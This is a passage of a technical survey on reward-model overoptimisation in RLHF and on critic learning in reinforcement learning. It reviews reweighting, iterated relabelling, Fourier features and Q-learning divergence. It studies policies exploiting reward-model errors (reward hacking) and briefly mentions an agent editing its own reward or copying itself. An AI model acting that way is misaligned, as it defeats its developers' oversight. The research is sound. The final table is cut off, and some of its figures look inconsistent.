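The novelty score can also miss uncertainty in the reward model, because caution trains its predictor on the policy's responses rather than on the comparisons used to train the reward model. In the correctness-and-length model, the comparison hardly reduced the uncertainty about the gap between a correct short answer and a wrong long one. If the policy regularly wrote both kinds of answer, both would become familiar to the predictor, and caution would give them almost no penalty. The wrong long answer would then keep its higher score.

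## Reweighting and relabelling data as the policy moves

Novelty penalties and ensembles can lower a suspicious score, but they add no information about what people prefer. Developers can also refit the reward model to the kind of response the policy now produces, either by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble those responses or by having annotators compare new responses.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reweight the data in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that a reward model fitted to early responses can stay wrong about later ones even with unlimited early data, because no network of limited size matches human preferences everywhere.

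### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose the true reward of a response depends only on its length $x$, in hundreds of words, and equals $4x - x^2$, which peaks at 200 words. The reward model can learn only straight lines, and it gets unlimited numerical labels for responses whose lengths are spread evenly over some range.

| Lengths in the training data | Best-fitting line | Score for 400 words (true reward 0) |
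|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 words | $2x + 0.67$ | 8.67 |
| 100 to 300 words | $3.67$ | 3.67 |
| 200 to 400 words | $-2x + 8.67$ | 0.67 |

The first line is never off by more than 0.67 on its own range. But it rises forever, so a policy trained on it writes longer and longer responses. More labels from the same range don't help, because the line is already the best one for that range. If the reward model could learn parabolas, three exact labels from any range would be enough, wherever the policy moved.

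This is covariate shift under misspecification, where the model class doesn't contain the true function. Canatar and colleagues' regression avoids the problem whenever its kernel can represent every pattern in the true function. Researchers who use a gold model try to imitate misspecification by making it much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they do this because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

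### Weighting old comparisons by the current policy

Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the compared responses and $\pi_i$ the current one. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each old comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and the annotator's choice cancel out of the weights because neither depends on the policy. Both language models assign an exact probability to any text, so developers can compute the weights without new samples or labels. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss gives the best reward model for the current policy's responses.

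The extra loss from having only $N$ comparisons is at most proportional to $W/\sqrt N$, where $W$ is the largest possible weight. If $W$ is a hundred times larger, the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many comparisons. Weights for text can be very large. If the current policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a pair 10 per cent more likely, the weight is about 13,800.

A few heavily weighted pairs then dominate the fit. If the log probability ratios are normally distributed, the effective number of comparisons shrinks by a factor of $e^{4\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used would count as about 5,100 pairs at a KL divergence of 1, 93 at 2 and fewer than two at 3.

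The line example shows the same limit. Suppose the policy's responses shift from 0–200 words to 100–300 words. Reweighting discards the old responses below 100 words and keeps those between 100 and 200, but it can't supply any above 200. The refitted line has a slope of 1, halfway between the old slope of 2 and the correct slope of 0. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in principle no range is entirely missing, but a finite dataset doesn't contain most possible responses.

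To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues put a mixture of 90 per cent old and 10 per cent current policy in the denominator, which limits each weight to 10. They then raise each weight to the power 0.001. This makes the weights almost equal, since none can exceed about 1.002 and a pair that has become $10^{17}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.96. They describe the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for a 106-token response that would require an exponent of about 0.01.

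The full procedure repeats four steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the original comparisons with the current weights, which are all 1 in the first round.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples with PPO.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the next reward model should be most accurate near it.
4. Reset the critic and the optimiser, then recompute the weights.

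Refitting more often worked less well. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the critic is inaccurate for a while after each reset and so gives poor advantage estimates.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

They first tried the method on a two-dimensional problem with a bumpy reward function and a reward model with only four hidden units. With exact weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

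The language-model experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and short chat responses (AlpacaFarm). An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, always choosing the response it scored higher.

| Task and policy | Before RL | DPO | PPO | Reweighting, 2 rounds | Reweighting, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
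| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

*Win rate in per cent against the reference responses, judged by the gold model, from Ackermann and colleagues. The first row averages three seeds and the others have one. The 6.9B policy used GRPO instead of PPO.*

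The method did best in every row, though its lead on chat was small. It also beat two related baselines. One weights the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities alone. The other retrains the reward model on the policy's own responses, preferring answers that agree with most of the others. The second did worse than PPO on summaries, scoring 57.1 per cent with Pythia 1B. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate was 57.0 per cent for PPO and 70.4 per cent for three rounds of reweighting. The three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

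However, the weights may not account for most of the improvement. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO had a win rate of 59.6 per cent, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5. That 1.1-point difference from the full method is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 across seeds in the main experiment. Three rounds of the full method reached 71.7, a larger gap, but this result also comes from one seed. Varying the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 showed no clear trend. Ackermann and colleagues report no run that refits the reward model with equal weights, which would be the most direct test.

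In a later paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why moving the reference helps. They argue that it leads the policy to flatter regions of the learned reward, where small changes to the policy barely affect the score. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a learned reward that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. In their experiments, moving the reference did lead to flatter regions where the learned reward was more accurate, and directly penalising the size of the policy gradient worked better than a KL penalty.

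Their theory assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, and they don't show that the penalty avoids flat regions where the reward model is wrong. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates every extra word has no sharp peaks, so measuring flatness would not reveal that error.

### New comparisons in repeated rounds

Reweighting can't add responses that are missing from the data, but annotators can label new ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of relabelling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy generated new pairs of responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round used 1,000 instructions, and most settings had eight seeds.

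The experiments varied what each round kept from the previous ones. The reward model could learn from all the comparisons so far, only the latest, or a fixed-size mixture. The policy could train on the latest reward model or on a combination of all of them. It could start again from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the last policy, or start from a point between the last policy's initial and final weights.

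Keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy worked best. After one round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, with restarts, it stayed positive with every method of combining the comparisons. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained after four. Averaging the reward models' scores or weights did no better than using the latest model, although combining them worked considerably better with the larger reward models.

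These results help separate the effect of where the data lie from the effect of how much there is. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, but its policy did much better, so location matters. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds improved the result further, which suggests that the reward models also had too little data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and each round here added only about 1,000.

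If misspecification had been the main problem, old comparisons could have made the fit worse. In the earlier example, a straight line fitted to all lengths from 0 to 400 words is flat, even though the true reward falls from 200 to 400 words. Keeping the old data helped instead, which suggests that the main problem was a shortage of comparisons. However, Wolf and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, a single round with 4,000 comparisons.

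Repeated rounds need not settle down. Suppose each round fits a line to the current range of lengths, which is always 200 words wide, and shifts the range by $s$ times the slope. If $c$ is the middle of the range, in hundreds of words, the slope is $4-2c$, and the next middle $c'$ satisfies

$$c' - 2 = (1-2s)(c-2).$$

With $s = 0.25$, the middle moves from 100 words to 150, then 175, and approaches the optimum. With $s = 1$, it alternates between 100 and 300 words forever, and with a larger $s$ the swings grow. More generally, Wolf and colleagues note that known theorems guarantee that retraining converges if, among other conditions, small changes to the reward model cause only small changes to the policy's responses, and that PPO doesn't ensure this.

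Shorter rounds avoid such large jumps. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Their best algorithm, which also chose pairs to reduce uncertainty about the reward, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The thousandfold gain they project is an extrapolation to a million comparisons.

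Training on new responses can improve a policy even without new human labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO on fixed comparisons won 49.7 per cent of judgements against human-written summaries. A reward model trained on the same comparisons then ranked new responses from the initial policy, and training with DPO on those rankings gave a win rate of 56.1 per cent. Better results from online than offline training therefore do not alone show that new labels corrected the reward model.

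### Does acting on an error correct it?

A more general argument is that an agent that never stops learning will correct its wrong generalisations. If the agent wrongly expects an unfamiliar action to go well, it takes the action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate, and the situation is no longer unfamiliar. The argument has two exceptions. Some actions can't be undone, such as editing one's own reward function or making copies of oneself. And an agent that deliberately avoids a state never gets the experience that would correct its estimate of that state's value.

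Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet the argument's main condition, because the reward model stays frozen. A policy that uses a phrase the reward model overrates gets a high score every time, and the critic learns to predict that score. New labels restore the correction. Wolf and colleagues' results support that part of the argument, because the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round.

The policy didn't always recover, even with new labels. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the policy was restarted each round, with old and new comparisons mixed in the same way, results improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy: the policy's responses had become less varied. New comparisons between two similar, poor responses also provide little information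 about good ones.

Asghari and colleagues had a related problem with much faster feedback. Earlier online algorithms, run in their set-up, improved at first and then collapsed, although new labels arrived with every batch. In their method, a response's training signal is its predicted probability of winning minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse, with no change to how the reward model was trained. The constant may help because, without it, training pushes the losing response's probability down as hard as it pushes the winner's up, and the probability taken from the loser can go to text that nobody has sampled or scored.

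None of these experiments involved irreversible actions, since every prompt starts afresh and developers can restore an old policy. But avoided states are still a problem for RLHF, because the policy writes fewer of the responses that the reward model underrates. Suppose the reference policy writes a good kind of response 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores it too low by 1 relative to everything else. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes it about once in 2.2 million attempts, so a round of 1,000 pairs would almost certainly contain none. If the reward model had overrated it by the same amount, nearly all responses in the new round would be of this kind, and annotators' labels would soon reveal the error.

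One remedy is to keep sampling from the reference policy. The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference, so 1,000 pairs would include about ten responses of the underrated kind. The online method in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) draws both responses from the current policy but always derives that policy from the original reference. Deriving it this way is much like the restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

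Another remedy is to fit the reward model optimistically. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds a bonus during fitting to favour reward functions under which the best attainable policy would score highly. If no comparison rules out a high score for a response, the bonus raises its score and the policy tries it. Trying an uncertain response is useful only if someone will then label it. For fixed data, Zhu and colleagues recommend the opposite approach, pessimism.

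Sending annotators only the uncertain pairs reduces the number of labels needed but can leave some errors undetected. *AERO* (2026) requests a true label when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about a pair, and otherwise uses the ensemble's own label. It trains the policy on the ensemble's labels but never retrains the ensemble on them, because that would gradually corrupt the ensemble. If all the members share an error, they agree, so the pair that would expose the error may never reach an annotator.

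### Too few comparisons, too simple a model, or wrong labels

A reward model can fail on the policy's new responses for any of these reasons, and the remedies differ.

| Cause | More comparisons of early responses | Reweighting old comparisons | New comparisons from the current policy | A larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Helps, slowly for rare responses | Can hurt, by reducing the effective number | Helps | Uncertain |
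| Model class can't fit | No help | Helps where old and new responses overlap | Helps until the policy moves again | Helps |
| Annotators share a bias | No help | No help | No help | No help; it may fit the bias more closely |

Developers can test for misspecification by fitting one reward model to the old and new comparisons together and comparing it with models fitted to each set separately. In the line example, separate lines for 0–200 and 200–400 words each have a mean squared error of 0.09, but a single line fitted to both ranges has an error of 1.42. A large enough model would fit both ranges well at once. The test needs enough held-out comparisons from each policy, because a large network can memorise a small dataset without learning the right function.

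The experiments on reweighting, repeated rounds and continual updating can't reveal wrong labels, because in each of them the same model provides the labels and defines the true reward. Asghari and colleagues sampled their simulated choices at random, but that noise averages out over many comparisons, whereas a bias shared by annotators does not. Suppose annotators give extra credit for length, so they judge a response of $x$ hundred words by $6x - x^2$ instead of the true reward $4x - x^2$. Small steps with fresh labels then lead the policy to 300 words, where the true reward is 3 instead of the possible 4. The policy settles there, and the reward model predicts new labels about as well as a straight line can, so more rounds of the same feedback would neither reveal nor correct the error.

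## Neural networks that underfit rapidly varying value functions

A critic can fail even when its network, unlike the straight-line reward model, is flexible enough, because training may end before the network learns the patterns with small eigenvalues. Yang and colleagues argue that this is common in reinforcement learning because values often vary much faster from state to state than rewards do.

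### A simple problem with a complicated value function

The state in the test problem is a single number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. The agent chooses between two actions at each step. Each action has its own rule for the next state, whose graph is a jagged line with ten kinks at random heights. The optimal value function has much finer detail than either rule.

A problem that Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed shows where such detail comes from. Leave out the choice of action for now. The next state is $2s$, minus 1 if the result is 1 or more. In binary notation this deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. The reward is the deleted digit, which is 1 for states of at least one half and 0 for the others. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward $k$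 steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, the value of a state with binary digits $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ is

$$V(s) = s_1 + \gamma s_2 + \gamma^2 s_3 + \cdots$$

Later rewards depend on finer digits. As the state moves from 0 to 1, each digit alternates between 0 and 1 twice as often as the digit before it.

| Digit | Cycles between 0 and 1 | Weight, $\gamma=0.5$ | Weight, $\gamma=0.9$ | Weight, $\gamma=0.99$ |
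|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 16 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 10th | 512 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the sum is exactly $2s$, a straight line, but at 0.99, a wave with 512 cycles has almost as much weight as a wave with one. The horizon also affects how rapidly the value varies. If only the first $H$ rewards count, the value depends on $H$ digits, and each additional step adds a wave with twice the frequency of the last.

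In the full problem, a second action lets the agent change a distant digit for a small reduction in reward. The optimal policy then switches between the actions so often that it has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 2,048 pieces for a discount factor of 0.9. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear policy that achieves at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$. They also note that a value function stays simple if the reward does not depend on the complicated parts of the state.

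Yang and colleagues found the same trend in their random problems. They replaced the reward with a single sine wave, so any other frequencies in the optimal value function had to come from the dynamics. Lengthening the horizon gave high frequencies more weight in that function, as did raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99.

### More training succeeds where more layers fail

Yang and colleagues tried to learn these values with fitted Q iteration, in which a network $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training target is $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The algorithm trains the network towards these targets, recomputes them with the updated network, and repeats. The data contained both actions at each of 1,000 evenly spaced states.

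After 400 passes through the data (epochs), a network with four layers of 400 units had missed much of the detail. Earlier work had blamed bootstrapping for this kind of underfitting, so Yang and colleagues trained the same network directly on the correct values, but it still underfitted. Bootstrapping can affect which patterns a network learns first, but this underfitting can occur without it. A twelve-layer network did no better in 400 epochs, whereas the four-layer network was large enough to fit well after 2,000.

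Training for five times as many steps may help less on harder problems. If learning time grows with the square of the frequency, it raises the highest frequency the network can fit by a factor of only 2.2, or about one more digit in the binary problem.

Control algorithms can also make only a limited number of updates, because they alternate between collecting data and training. When Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network with more updates for each new observation, performance improved on a simulated walker but collapsed on a four-legged running task.

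### How Fourier features change the kernel

Their remedy replaces the network's first layer with sine waves of random frequency. For an input $x$ with $d$ components, each unit computes

$$\sin(w\cdot x + c),$$

where the components of $w$ come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\pi b/d$, and $c$ is uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The bandwidth $b$ sets how high the initial frequencies are. Ordinary layers follow, and training adjusts all the weights, including the frequencies.

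The effect on the kernel is easiest to calculate if $x$ is a single number and only a linear layer on top of the waves learns. The kernel is then the inner product of the features at two inputs. Averaged over the random frequencies and phases, each feature contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(wx+c)\sin(wz+c)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(w(x-z)\big)\big] = \tfrac12\, e^{-(\pi b)^2 (x-z)^2/2}.$$

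This kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs. When $b = 1$, an update at one state moves the prediction at a state 0.1 away by 95 per cent as much as it moves the prediction at the updated state. This falls to 64 per cent when $b = 3$ and 29 per cent when $b = 5$.

Narrowing the kernel also evens out the learning speeds. The eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ cycles across the interval is roughly proportional to $e^{-2k^2/b^2}$. With $b = 3$, the network learns a five-cycle wave about 200 times more slowly than a one-cycle wave, but with $b = 5$ only about seven times more slowly. Faster learning of high frequencies means slower learning of low ones, because the kernel value of a state with itself is one half for every bandwidth, which fixes the sum of the eigenvalues. Yang and colleagues also computed the full network's more complicated kernel and found that a larger bandwidth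 made it narrower and its eigenvalues more equal.

With Fourier features, a four-layer network fitted the test problem in 400 epochs using bootstrapped targets. But the test favours a narrow kernel, because the training data covered the whole range of states and the network hardly had to generalise. In *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on the mountain car problem, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained networks on the correct values in some regions of the state space and tested them in others. A network with high-frequency Fourier features fitted the training regions more precisely than an ordinary network, but only the ordinary network generalised well to the held-out regions.

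### Gains and losses on control tasks

Yang and colleagues then used Fourier features in soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on eight simulated tasks. Networks with these features learned faster on the more complex tasks and about equally fast on the simpler ones. On the four-legged running task, they matched the ordinary network with a sixth of the updates, which reduced training time by 32 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic, since using the features only in the policy network made almost no difference.

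They also removed the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that many algorithms use to compute bootstrapped targets. Without it, ordinary networks failed on all eight tasks. Networks with Fourier features kept their full performance on two, lost some on three and failed on the other three. (The main text of the paper gives a rosier summary, with only minor losses on seven tasks, but the detailed results in its appendix don't support that.)

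The initial kernel explains the one-dimensional problem better than it explains these tasks. The best bandwidths for control were between 0.0001 and 0.003. At such low frequencies, a sine wave is nearly a straight line over inputs of ordinary size, so the kernel starts out very broad. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) recommends small bandwidths for the opposite reason, to favour slowly varying functions. It also includes a gridworld in which an ordinary network blurs together states of high and low value, and it suggests larger bandwidths for such cases.

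Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared the two designs and found that training raised the frequencies in both to similar levels, far above their initial values, unless the initial frequencies were already too high for the network to learn well. They attribute most of this rise to the general growth of the network's weights. The local kernel on control tasks therefore comes largely from feature learning, and one could not have predicted it from the initial kernel.

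High frequencies make the critic more sensitive to small changes in its input. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added moderate noise to the observations at test time, the advantage of Fourier features disappeared. Late in training on the four-legged running task, the agent with Fourier features scored about 250 and the ordinary agent about 400, although the Fourier agent was ahead with little noise. The same noise moved the Fourier features about five times as far, on average, as the corresponding features of an ordinary network. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and so limits the frequencies, recovered part of the lost performance, but ordinary networks with weight decay were at least as robust on every task.

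### When an update raises its own target

A broad kernel causes a second problem under bootstrapping. If the kernel links a state to the next one, an update that raises the first state's value also raises the next state's value, and therefore the target. The gap between prediction and target then closes more slowly than it would with a fixed target, and can even widen.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive a condition under which this cannot prevent convergence. Let $i$ and $j$ stand for state-action pairs, $\rho_i$ for the share of pair $i$ in the training data, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. If the kernel $K$ is constant, Q-learning converges to the correct values when every pair $i$ satisfies

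$$\alpha K_{ii}\rho_i < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j \;<\; (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i.$$

The first inequality prevents a step from overshooting. The second compares how much training on a pair reduces its error with how much training on other pairs can increase it. Let $E$ be the largest error at any pair. The target at that pair may be wrong by up to $\gamma E$ in the same direction, so training on the pair reduces its error by at least $\alpha K_{ii}\rho_i(1-\gamma)E$. At any other pair, the gap between prediction and target can be as large as $(1+\gamma)E$, and correcting it may push the first prediction the wrong way by up to $\alpha|K_{ij}|\rho_j(1+\gamma)E$. If these pushes add up to less than the reduction, the largest error must shrink.

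With uniform sampling, the shares cancel:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}|K_{ij}| \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,K_{ii}.$$

For a discount factor of 0.5, the off-diagonal entries in a row may add up to at most one third of the diagonal entry. For 0.99, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. The one-dimensional problem has 2,000 recorded state-action pairs, so at 0.99 the average off-diagonal entry would have to be below about 0.00025 per cent of the diagonal entry. Achiam and colleagues call their condition "extremely restrictive" and think the networks used in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

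Yet many of those networks learn successfully, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B ends the episode with a reward of 1. Training visits both equally often, the discount factor is 0.99, and the kernel value is 1 for each state with itself and 0.9 between them. That is 180 times the limit. The errors follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}e_A\\ e_B\end{pmatrix} \propto -\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.99\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}e_A\\ e_B\end{pmatrix}.$$

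The product of the two matrices has eigenvalues of 0.90 and 0.21. Both are positive, so both errors shrink to zero. The update at A also moves B's value, but training at B has a fixed target and moves it back.

Achiam and colleagues measured the kernels of small networks before training. Ordinary ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged, typically had the largest off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal. Networks of sine units had smaller off-diagonal entries by the same measure. Adding layers made these entries larger relative to the diagonal for every type of unit.

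Achiam and colleagues also built an algorithm that multiplies the errors in each batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix, so that each prediction moves towards its own target without disturbing the others. It was generally stable without a target network, but with ReLU units it still diverged occasionally, perhaps because the correction covers only the state-action pairs in the batch. Removing interference doesn't guarantee a better agent. In a standard algorithm, sine units brought the updates closer to their targets but generally performed worse than ReLU units, though the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for sine units.

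### Overrated actions that are missing from the data

In the example with A and B, training on B kept the target from diverging. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, often lacks this correction. The target includes the value of the best next action according to the current network, and the data may not include that action.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turned this into a test for divergence. Take one recorded pair $x$, and let $x^*$ be the next state with the action the network rates highest there. Each training step at $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gap between target and prediction by

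$$1 + \eta\,\big[\gamma K(x^*,x) - K(x,x)\big].$$

If the bracket is positive, the target moves away faster than the prediction approaches it.

For example, let the reward at $x$ be 1 and the true value of $x^*$ be 0, so the correct value of $x$ is 1. Both predictions start at 0, with $K(x,x) = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Training steps | Value of $x$ if $K(x^*,x)=0$ | Value of $x$ if $K(x^*,x)=0.9$ | Value of $x$ if $K(x^*,x)=1.2$ |
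|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 29 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 8.2 | 215 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 9.2 | none |

With a kernel value of 1.2, the predictions grow without limit. With 0.9, they converge, so the critic passes the divergence test, but they converge to a value nine times too high because nothing in the data corrects the value of $x^*$.

For a whole dataset, the bracket becomes the matrix $\gamma K(X^*,X) - K(X,X)$, where $X$ lists all the recorded pairs and $X^*$ their preferred successors. Yue and colleagues prove that the error diverges if this matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, provided the preferred actions and the relative sizes of the kernel's entries have stopped changing. They call the largest eigenvalue the self-excite eigenvalue measure. They trained critics with different discount factors on simulated robot data, and the measure was positive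 for the runs that diverged.

The growth can be faster than exponential because the kernel grows along with the weights. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the reciprocal of the value falls linearly and reaches zero at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to the reciprocal over steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a breakdown at step 605, which is when the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers.

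The kernel value between $x$ and $x^*$ can exceed that of $x$ with itself only if the gradient is longer at $x^*$ than at $x$. This is likely in ReLU networks because they behave like linear functions far from the origin and their gradients grow with the input. In a two-layer example, training at (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the prediction at (0.1, 0.2). The predicted values of extreme actions therefore increase the most and become the highest, and these inflated values enter the targets. In the runs that diverged, the actions with the highest predicted values did move to the edge of the permitted range.

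Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size, removes this dependence on the size of the input. With it, the kernel in the same example was largest at the training point and declined with distance. Weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularisation, didn't prevent divergence. Adding layer normalisation to one leading algorithm raised its total score on nine tasks from about 50 to about 300 when only 1 per cent of the recorded steps were used, but made little difference with the full data.

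A penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions can also prevent divergence, but on one maze task Yue and colleagues found no strength at which it worked alone. With a weak penalty the values diverged, and with a strong one the agent copied poor behaviour and never got out of the maze. Combining the weak penalty with layer normalisation worked.

The theory doesn't include a slowly updated target network, and Yue and colleagues can't explain why the preferred actions and the kernel stabilise. They also say it doesn't extend to agents that keep collecting data, because new data keep changing the kernel. Still, in two online tasks, layer normalisation allowed soft actor-critic to learn without a target network. When it had neither, its scores stayed near zero.

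### Which conditions hold for language-model critics?

Critics for language models have large off-diagonal kernel entries. Successive states differ by a single token, and Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that gradients at neighbouring tokens were closely aligned throughout training, while those at tokens further apart were less aligned. Language models are also usually trained without discounting, and with $\gamma = 1$ the right-hand side of Achiam and colleagues' convergence condition is zero, so the condition can't hold. Failing the condition doesn't imply divergence, as the example with A and B showed.

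The self-exciting loop also requires a target that changes with the critic, which some language-model training lacks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the only reward comes at the end and $\lambda = 1$, so the target at every token is the observed outcome. *TPPO* (2026) likewise trains its critic on whether the final answer was correct. With $\lambda < 1$, the targets contain the critic's predictions, but PPO normally computes these targets from a saved copy of the critic before each round of updates, so an update can raise its own target only in the next round.

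PPO also largely avoids the overrated unseen actions that drive divergence in offline learning. Its critic estimates the value of states under the current policy, and its targets use only states that the policy reached. Those states are in the same batch, so training corrects their values too. This protection would weaken if developers reused old responses, and it would disappear if they trained a Q-function on recorded text and took the maximum over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. However, modern language models already contain normalisation layers similar to those that helped Yue and colleagues.

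Underfitting is the more likely problem for these critics because it does not depend on bootstrapping or unseen actions. Suppose a model solving an equation has an 80 per cent chance of success until it writes a wrong digit, which reduces the chance to 10 per cent. A critic that spreads this drop evenly over 50 tokens lowers its prediction by only 0.014 at each token. With one-step advantages, the wrong digit is then penalised no more than the correct tokens around it.

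## The order in which temporal-difference learning fits a value function

The kernels of ordinary networks bias them towards slowly varying patterns, so a critic may smooth over a sudden drop in value. Bootstrapping counteracts this bias. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that temporal-difference (TD) learning quickly corrects errors in the value differences between successive states but takes much longer to correct an error common to those states. They argue that this order also harms generalisation, because a network that learns fine distinctions early in training develops features that represent each state separately.

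### Learning speeds in a table of values

The effect appears even without a neural network. Suppose the critic is a table with a separate number for each state, so an update at one state doesn't change the predictions for the others. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under a fixed policy, and let $R$ be the vector of expected rewards. The true values then satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P V^\pi$.

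Monte Carlo learning moves each prediction towards the average observed return. With small steps and equal training on all states, the error $E = V - V^\pi$ shrinks as $e^{-t}$ everywhere, where $t$ is the number of updates per state times the learning rate. The TD target is $R + \gamma P V$, which contains the errors at the next states, so

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,E.$$

Now suppose the error is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $m$. From any state, the average error at the next state is then $m$ times the error at the current one. The target is wrong by $\gamma m$ times the current error, which leaves a gap of $1-\gamma m$ times the error for training to close:

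$$E(t) = e^{-(1-\gamma m)\,t}\,E(0).$$

An error that is the same at every state has $m = 1$, and one that changes sign at every step has $m = -1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, temporal-difference learning reduces these errors at rates of 0.01 and 1.99, so at time 2 about 98 per cent of the constant error remains but only about 2 per cent of the alternating one. Monte Carlo learning would leave 13.5 per cent of each.

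With a discount factor of 0.99, if every prediction is too low by 1, every target is too low by 0.99, and the discrepancy between them is only 0.01. If the errors instead alternate between 1 and −1 from one state to the next, each target is wrong in the opposite direction from its prediction, and the discrepancy is 1.99.

Suppose an agent alternates forever between state A, where it receives a reward of 1, and state B, where it receives none. Its predictions of the two states' values both start at zero.

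| Time | TD: A | TD: B | Monte Carlo: A | Monte Carlo: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 43.45 | 43.02 |
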